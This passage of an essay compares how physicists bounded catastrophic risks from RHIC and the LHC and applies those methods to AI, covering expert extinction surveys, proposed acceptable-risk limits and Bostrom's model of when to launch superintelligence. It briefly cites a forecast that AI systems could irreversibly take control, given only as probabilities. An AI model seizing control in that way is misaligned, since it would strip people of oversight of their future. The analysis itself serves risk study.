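| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | No useful limit |

The limit disappears for the collisions most like those at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets and that iron would do nearly as well as gold. This is a sensible judgement, but it means the figure of 1 in 50 billion comes partly from theory. They admitted that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit if critics were free to choose the worst assumptions. They pointed out that a gap in this evidence does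 not make a strangelet any more likely.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that would leave a strangelet moving slowly, as can happen when two cosmic rays meet almost head-on in space. A slow strangelet would drift until it became part of a new star, then convert the star into strange matter and release at least as much energy as a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets were causing many more. This limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

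This argument has a different weakness, because a strangelet might last long enough to start growing at RHIC but decay in space long before a star formed around it. The Moon's survival rules out that kind of strangelet, unless strangelets form only at rest, in which case neither argument excludes it. Kent examined such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* and agreed that they do not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

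An upper limit is also easy to misread. The true chance may be zero, and a limit of 1 in 50 million does not mean that anybody expects one disaster in 50 million such programmes. Dar and colleagues made the opposite mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of catastrophe over that time would be 63 percent. As Kent pointed out, their limit is consistent with RHIC probably destroying the Earth in that period.

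The main public worry about the LHC was that it might create black holes. In theory, tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, but nobody has observed this. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) considered what would happen if they were stable. Cosmic rays would then have created them in white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them, and any that could threaten the Earth would have consumed those stars long ago. Astronomers know of white dwarfs that are billions of years old, so the case for the LHC's safety does not depend on evaporation alone.

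### Observers exist only where no disaster occurred

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears that catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) explain in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, however common catastrophes are. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves in one of the rare places it had missed.

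One way around this is to look at things whose destruction would have left us alive. If a strangelet or black hole had consumed Mars, the planet's mass would still affect the orbits of the other planets, and people on Earth could study what had happened. The other planets and the oldest stars have survived, which is evidence against such disasters. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because it travels at the speed of light and would kill observers the instant they could first see it.

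Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to limit the estimated rate of vacuum decay. They assumed that a region of space escapes catastrophe for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average wait for one. If τ were short, few regions would last long enough to form planets late in the universe's history, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is longer than 1.1 billion years. That means catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years on average. They took from the RHIC study the claim that such events occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as colliders cause them. Dividing by a thousand gave a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for colliders.

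Tegmark and Bostrom's correction soon had to be revised. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Adrian Kent objected that most catastrophes cannot destroy a planet before it exists. If the danger starts only when a planet forms, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving their first few billion years, so the Earth's date of formation is no evidence about that chance. The revised version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, in which they thank Kent and others for finding loopholes, uses the date only for vacuum decay, which would permanently ruin the region. Kent also disputed the factor of a thousand, because on cautious assumptions the RHIC study supports only a factor of ten, which would make the limit a hundred times weaker.

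### When the argument itself may be flawed

RHIC had been running for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in its safety case. The episode is one of the main examples in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who ask what a tiny probability means when the people who calculated it can make mistakes. A safety report gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs the chance of disaster all told, which is:

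P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, because the argument is either sound or flawed and a disaster could happen in either case.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very good, and the reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, disaster remains unlikely, say another 1 in 1,000. Then:

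P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The resulting risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 99.9 percent of this risk, so a lower estimate in the report would hardly change the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole at the LHC would cause a disaster. With the same chances of a flaw, the risk would still be about one in a million.

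The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, which was far too low, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

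An argument with more steps has more chances to contain an error. The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the limit the argument sets on the annual chance of catastrophe.

One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high. That is true of middling probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90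 percent chance that the argument is wrong and that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely disaster would be if the argument failed. If the second 1 in 1,000 in the example were one in a million instead, the total would fall to about two in a billion, close to the original claim. For strangelets, there is a case for a low number, because the evidence from the Moon could be flawed without making strangelets any more likely. Ord and colleagues accept that such a case might exist, but they want someone to make it before anyone relies on it. The formula therefore shows that readers can't take the one in a billion at face value, but not that the true risk is one in a million.

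A second argument can help a lot if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw have a one in a million chance of both failing. If the chance of disaster when both fail is 1 in 1,000, the flaws add only one in a billion to the risk, and the original claim becomes believable again. This is the strength of the LHC's safety case, where evaporation and the survival of white dwarfs each give a reason not to worry about black holes. Kent notes, however, that the theoretical and observational cases against strangelets overlap, because a mistake in the theory could undermine both. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team estimate the risk while another tries to prove that the danger is real.

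### Expert estimates for AI

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of LA-602. The research group AI Impacts notes that researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. Physicists knew how energy moves between nuclei and electrons, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system more capable than any human would behave. Nor can anyone point to natural events that have tested the danger billions of times. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible.

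In a large 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that individual answers ranged from effectively zero to near certainty. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

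*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports a newer survey of people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, many of them may not have been experts, and the wording was slightly different, so the result does not show that expert opinion has moved from 5 percent to 50.

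Well-known individuals disagree just as widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of 20 percent from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. AI Impacts cites two self-described optimists who put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years.

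These people were answering different questions. Irving stated no time limit, and Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Amodei was talking about something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. A person could consistently answer 5 percent to one of these questions and 30 percent to another, so an average of the answers would have no clear meaning.

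The estimates should not be discarded for being subjective. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them with the judgements of the engineers who warned against launching Challenger. Those engineers had no large trials to rely on either, but someone still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, a decision-maker has to use the evidence available, which includes the considered opinion of people who build the systems. That opinion is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who calls the risk negligible.

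The estimates are much less useful for close decisions. If a programme would be worthwhile at a 3 percent risk but not at 8 percent, a survey whose answers run from zero to near certainty cannot settle whether to go ahead. Adding more respondents won't help much if they have all read the same papers and overlook the same things. The questions are also about the future of AI as a whole, whereas a developer usually has to decide whether to train one model or delay it by a few months, and needs to know how much that decision changes the risk. A person could think that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that one more month of testing would barely change it.

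Applying the flawed-argument formula to a high estimate, such as 10 percent, might raise or lower it somewhat but will not multiply it by a thousand. The formula matters more when a developer argues that its AI is safe. Suppose the developer is 90 percent sure that the argument is sound, and accepts that the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent if it were not. The risk is then at least 1 percent, however low the argument's own estimate is. To bring that part of the risk down to one in a million, the developer would have to be 99.999 percent sure that the argument was sound. The physicists at RHIC had far better theory to work with than AI developers do, and their safety case still had a gap that went unnoticed for years.

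## Setting the level of risk that would be acceptable

Deciding whether to go ahead requires both an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. It is best to set the limit first, because scientists who already have an estimate and want the experiment to run can easily persuade themselves that the risk is low enough.

The physicists who reviewed RHIC's safety in 1999 invited this suspicion. The first version of their report said that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected, though he attributed the claim to confusion. The physicists then withdrew the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent argued that people should agree on limits well before any risky experiment, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in it.

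### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of ending the world comes from a 1959 article in the magazine *American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton about the atomic bomb. According to the passage AI Impacts quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly less, Buck wrote, so the work continued.

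Hans Bethe did not believe that anyone had calculated such a figure. According to Inside Science, he wrote a rebuttal after H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, prompted him to by repeating it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Scientific American reports that Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, he suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

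Compton, however, lived for three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it. Kent finds this hard to explain if Buck had got the story wrong, since the article made Compton look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Both accounts may be partly right. A limit expresses how much risk a person is willing to take, so Compton could have named three in a million without basing it on any calculation.

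About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the number of people who died on an average day of the Second World War. If only people alive at the time counted, a bomb that shortened the war by a few days might have justified the risk. But the figure leaves out everyone born since. Buck quotes Compton as saying that Nazi slavery would be better than taking a chance on the end of mankind. Taken literally, that rules out even a risk of three in a million. Compton's remark also compares the risk with a German victory, and Germany had surrendered two months before the first test. Anyone who sets a limit by the size of the benefit has to reconsider it when the benefit shrinks.

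### What a "safe" collider could be allowed to do

Dar and colleagues called their upper limit on the risk of catastrophe at RHIC, 2 in 100 million over ten years, "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied this limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Kent then asked whether the government would have let RHIC run if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation, and it plainly would not have.

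Kent argues that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing all six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. The argument relies on two assumptions from standard risk analysis. The first is that people are averse to risk, so a gamble is no better than receiving its average result for certain. The second is that the harm to society from many deaths at once is at least the harm from one death multiplied by the number of deaths. Someone who would forbid the 120 deaths but allow the gamble has to reject one of these assumptions.

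Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk of catastrophe by the world's population. Each person's risk would be tiny, about the same as an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, which gives his objection some appeal. But if six billion people each ran that risk separately, about 120 would die. De Rújula would have to explain why the same risk to each person matters less when everyone would die together.

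Kent would test anyone who relies only on an upper limit on the risk by asking whether they would still go ahead if the true risk were that high. RHIC's defenders also had theoretical arguments, which Kent left out of the comparison.

To find a stricter limit, Kent started from a British rule on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board told operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent used five. A catastrophe that killed all six billion people on Earth would kill 1.2 billion times as many, so an equally strict limit on its yearly risk is 1 in a million divided by 1.2 billion, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵.

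Counting future generations makes the limit stricter still. Kent supposed that ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century. That gives 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10², or 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. The upper bound on the risk from RHIC, averaged over ten years, was two million times Kent's first limit and 20 trillion times the second.

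Kent defends counting future people by noting that the British rule on waste gives them at least as much protection as people alive now. But that rule protects people who will actually live near the waste, and it doesn't imply that never being born is a loss to anyone. The stricter limit of 10⁻²² therefore requires an impersonal view, and someone with a person-affecting view can reject it while accepting 10⁻¹⁵.

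People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put the natural risk at about one in a billion a year, so RHIC's upper limit of two in a billion would have narrowly failed. Kent also rejected the reasoning, because an artificial risk adds to the natural one and people may be able to avoid both. Nearly everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, for example, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

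Critics also told Kent that such strict limits would halt progress. He answered that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper bound on RHIC's risk. That is a good reply for a collider, which can wait, but it doesn't show that anyone could demonstrate a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵. No safety argument is that reliable. If there is even a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is, that possibility alone adds 10⁻¹² to the risk. In practice, a project could meet Kent's limits only if scientists knew of no plausible way it could cause a disaster.

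### Engineering limits and their units

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, examines industries in which regulators decide what risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. American nuclear operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter. British regulators rely less on fixed numbers. They require operators to reduce risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, a principle known as "as low as reasonably practicable". This prevents operators from treating a numerical limit as permission to ignore cheap improvements.

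American military planners had to set similar limits for nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* traces them to a 1955 Army study of fifty years of natural disasters in the United States. The Army matched each disaster with a nuclear explosion that would do similar damage, and reasoned that because the country had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. The resulting peacetime limits allowed a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an accidental explosion above 10 megatons and a 1 in 125 annual chance of one between 1 and 10 kilotons.

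The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) adopted these figures as the best available but called them debatable. It pointed out that people tend to see natural disasters as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame the military and scientists for a nuclear accident. It concluded that a chance of accidental explosion was acceptable only if national defence required it. The Army's reasoning has the same weakness as the asteroid test, because the risk of accidental explosions would add to the risk a country already faces from earthquakes and floods.

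These limits cannot be compared until their units match:

| What the limit covers | Limit as stated | Chance over a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an American aircraft | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 330,000 for an aircraft flying 3,000 hours |
| Damage to an American reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 25 for a fleet of 400 reactors |
| Accidental explosion of 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 per year, for all such weapons | 1 in 125 |
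| Accidental explosion above 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 per year, for all such weapons | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death of everyone alive (Kent) | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The aircraft figure is 100,000 times lower than the reactor figure mostly because it is measured per hour rather than per year. Over a year, a busy aircraft at its limit is about 30 times less likely to fail than a reactor at its limit. The aircraft limit applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure, so an aircraft's total risk can be higher. Compton's figure of three in a million does not belong in the table because it was for a single project.

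Confusing the units of a risk limit could be dangerous. The weapons limits covered the whole stockpile for a year, but a designer needed a limit for one weapon over its lifetime. To find it, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project multiplied the yearly limit by the weapon's life in years and divided by the number of weapons. The yearly limit for weapons of 1 to 10 megatons was 1 in 20,000. With 1,000 such weapons, each kept for ten years, the lifetime limit for one weapon would be 1 in 2 million. If designers instead applied the yearly limit of 1 in 20,000 to each weapon, the stockpile could average one accident every twenty years.

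A yearly figure can also make a large risk sound small. The limit for weapons below 1 kiloton was a 1 in 20 chance of an explosion each year, which gives a 39 percent chance of at least one within ten years. The 1957 report called that too high and proposed a stricter limit.

After converting the limits to the same period, we still have to compare the harms. An airliner that carries 200 people and flies 3,000 hours a year at the aircraft limit has 0.0006 expected deaths a year. For a disaster that kills eight billion people, the same number of expected deaths means a limit of about 1 in 13 trillion a year. The weapons limits were far looser. Hellman estimated that natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, and the 1957 report set the peacetime limits at roughly a tenth of the disaster rate, which suggests about 50 expected deaths a year. Applied to everyone alive, that allows a risk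 of 1 in 160 million a year. Kent's limit is millions of times stricter, although he too was only asking for consistency with existing policy. Officials accepted more risk for weapons they thought essential than for a waste site, so the acceptable risk depends heavily on which policy one chooses to match.

Even the looser policy can rule out risks that people live with. In a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applied the full disaster rate to nuclear war. If a war would kill 100 million Americans, the annual chance of one would have to stay below 1 in 200,000. Hellman's preliminary estimate put the actual risk at least 100 times higher, and possibly 1,000 times.

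### Expected value, cost-benefit analysis and precaution

Someone who decides by expected value accepts a risk when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies this to the release of an AI model. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for one product, but Häggström would not forbid the release on that calculation alone.

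A large enough harm can outweigh any benefit, however unlikely the harm is. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, a one in a million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Some estimates of the future population are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of trillions. Häggström thinks the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street may be higher than that, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. A rule that forbade every action with such a chance of catastrophe would make ordinary life impossible.

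Defenders of expected value can answer, as Ord and colleagues did about the dropped pencil, that chances this remote roughly cancel out. Besides, the problem arises only when the probability is tiny. Häggström puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages, and people can take a 10 percent chance of death seriously without relying on an exotic theory.

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on deaths so that officials can compare them with other costs. American agencies start from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

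Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, use cost-benefit analysis to judge a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Because the benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so it would exceed the cost even without counting future generations.

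The same prices can set a limit on a dangerous programme. A one in a million chance of killing everyone means 330 expected deaths among 330 million Americans, or $2.3 billion at $7 million per death. To be acceptable, a programme with that risk would have to be worth more than $2.3 billion to Americans, and even more if foreigners' lives count. It should also adopt any safety measure that costs less than the dollar value of the risk it removes.

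These prices come from small risks, though, and don't apply to large ones. At $7 million a life, the price of a 10 percent chance of death is $700,000, but many people would refuse that amount, and hardly anyone would sell their life for $7 million. Analysts can still use the price as a minimum, because a programme that fails the test at $7 million a life also fails at any higher figure. If a programme carries a 10 percent risk, passing the test is only weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

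Others object that cost-benefit analysis gives too little weight to people who might never be born. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government which gave them full weight would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, and voters would remove it from office. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their argument is persuasive about what a democracy can sustain, but it doesn't show that future people matter less.

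Advocates of precaution would avoid the worst outcome without first trying to quantify it. Percy Bridgman took a strict view of this kind in the 1946 warning about the underwater bomb test. Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, quotes his opinion that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked exceedingly weak. Sunstein's advice to take special precautions against the worst case belongs to the same tradition.

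The usual objection is that caution can also end in catastrophe. A country that refuses to develop a vaccine because the research is dangerous may suffer a pandemic that the vaccine would have stopped. A rule against risking mass death gives no guidance when both choices carry that risk. Sunstein has criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle for this reason.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers the objection by limiting when the rule applies. He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when there are no reliable probabilities, the alternatives have unacceptable worst outcomes, and people care little about gaining more than the cautious choice guarantees. The threats must also be realistic. A collider that can wait a year for more study comes close to meeting these conditions. The conditions are harder to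 apply to AI, because its supporters expect enormous gains and may care about them a great deal.

Häggström concludes more modestly that AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. This rule sets no threshold for "small", but it requires developers to wait when nobody knows the probability.

For RHIC, the choice of principle made little difference. If the risk had been at its upper limit, the 120 expected deaths, valued at $7 million each, would have amounted to a loss of $840 million, so a study that halved the risk would have been worth up to $420 million. Physicists could have done a great deal of theoretical work for much less. The choice matters more when delay would cause large losses and success would bring large benefits, which is how developers describe AI.

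### Limits proposed for AI

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is one of the few people to have stated the highest risk of extinction from AI they would accept. He calls this limit the "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. For eight billion people, a 2 percent risk means 160 million expected deaths, more than 20,000 times as many as Compton's limit implied for the population of 1945.

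Häggström warns developers against using such a figure for each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, the total chance would pass 50 percent by the 35th release. To keep the total for those 35 releases at 2 percent, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700. Competing companies would also have to share the total, since each can endanger everyone.

Experts agree more on the need for limits than on how to set them. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated some or all of 98 statements in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). They supported setting a level above which risks are unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which no further safety measures are necessary (0.91). Between the two, they thought developers should keep reducing the risk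 unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90), much as British nuclear operators do.

The experts only mildly supported basing the limits on expert opinion (0.63), other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving (−0.02). They were also neutral about a strict rule against releasing a system above the limit (0.00), mainly because they considered risk estimates unreliable. Many preferred that a company exceeding a limit examine the system more closely before releasing it (1.49).

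That preference is understandable, but it makes a limit weak, because a company could exceed an "unacceptable" level of risk, study the system further and release it anyway. The experts also expected companies to play down risks to stay within their limits (1.44), which is a reason for a stricter rule. Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask the experts whether limits were a suitable tool for AI, and acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that limits were suitable.

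The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, has proposed a risk limit that a government could enforce. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggested that outside assessors estimate the existential risk each company creates, and that the government require companies to keep that risk below a limit such as 1 percent a month. The group gave the figure as an example and stressed its uncertainty.

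The example covers the period between AI that can do all of a company's coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period would last a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take control. The AI Futures Project supposes that regulation could reduce the chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it puts the average risk at roughly 1 percent per company per month.

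It does not show the calculation, but the figures can be reconstructed. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. A 75 percent chance of takeover over that time implies a risk of about 2.5 percent per company per month. If regulation cuts this monthly risk to 1 percent, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58 percent, so the chance of a takeover is about 42 percent, close to the stated 40.

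This works only if the period stays at about a year and a half, but the regulation is meant to slow companies down. Suppose it added a year, about as much as the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain by acting alone. Three companies, each running a 1 percent risk a month for 30 months, would create a 60 percent chance of takeover. To hold the total at 40 percent, each company's monthly risk would have to average just under 0.6 percent. A monthly limit alone can permit more total risk the longer companies take.

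The AI Futures Project itself calls a takeover risk of 1 percent a month "enormously high" and compares it with the aircraft limit of one in a billion per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 in a billion per hour. A takeover would also be far more harmful than a plane crash, because it would mean permanent loss of human control and possibly extinction.

Enforcing the limit would be difficult, since assessors would have to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one when expert estimates of the danger from AI range from almost zero to near certainty. Companies would also press them for lower estimates. Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks companies may find 1 percent extremely hard to achieve. It chose the figure by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk without losing its lead, and would adjust it if China slowed down or sped up. Compton and Kent, by contrast,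 asked how much risk a project could justify. A 40 percent chance of losing control of the future may be the lowest risk a country can achieve alone and still be unacceptable.

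## Working out what delay costs

A risk that would otherwise look unacceptable may look acceptable to someone who will die without the technology. Bostrom applies this argument to superintelligence in unusual detail. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and asks which launch date would give the people alive today the longest and best lives. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would greatly lengthen life and that the average life expectancy of existing people is the right thing to maximise. It does not depend on profit or on a race with a rival.

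### The risk at which launching breaks even

In the simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

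Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. The average life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years with a launch and 40 years if the launch never happens. Launching therefore gives the longer average life if x is below about 97 percent.

The general rule also allows for better or worse lives. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − x)q1/m1. Launching is better if:

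x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

| Life expectancy after success | Break-even risk if life is no better | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

By this rule, even 20 extra years would justify a one in three chance of killing everyone. But the rule compares launching now only with never launching, so it can't show that now is the best time. At a 90 percent risk, launching now gives an average of 140 years, compared with 40 for never launching. If a few years of work could bring the risk down to 10 percent, launching then would be far better.

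### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom's second model therefore lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk. The risk falls by the same fraction g every year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). If the risk is currently p, a slightly longer wait has three effects, which can all be measured in 1,400-year lives:

- The chance of a successful launch rises at the rate rp.
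- People die before the launch at the rate m0, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a long life.
- Everyone else gets a little more ordinary life first, which is worth m1.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when rp + m1 = m0(1 − p). Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent takes eight months to fall to p*. The table shows the best wait for other cases, with p* in the second column.

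| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
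| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These figures match Bostrom's table, except that the table lists 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4, an error that a reader noticed.

A low initial risk usually favours an immediate launch because there is little danger left to remove, and people keep dying during the wait. The wait is also short when progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Waits are long when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still worth having. With no progress, launching at a 95 percent risk is better in the model than never launching, since a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 70 years of life, compared with 40 without a launch.

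The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, to produce an average of 40 more years of life. For eight billion people, this means about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8 percent and the risk of catastrophe falling by 10 percent a year, the risk at which it is best to launch drops from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is then around a decade instead of eight months, or somewhat less because today's population will age during the wait. The 97 percent figure doesn't change, because it depends only on total life expectancy.

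Discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, also favors waiting in this model. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and an ordinary one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If the risk is 50 percent and never falls, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by half every year, discounting makes almost no difference, because the wait is short anyway.

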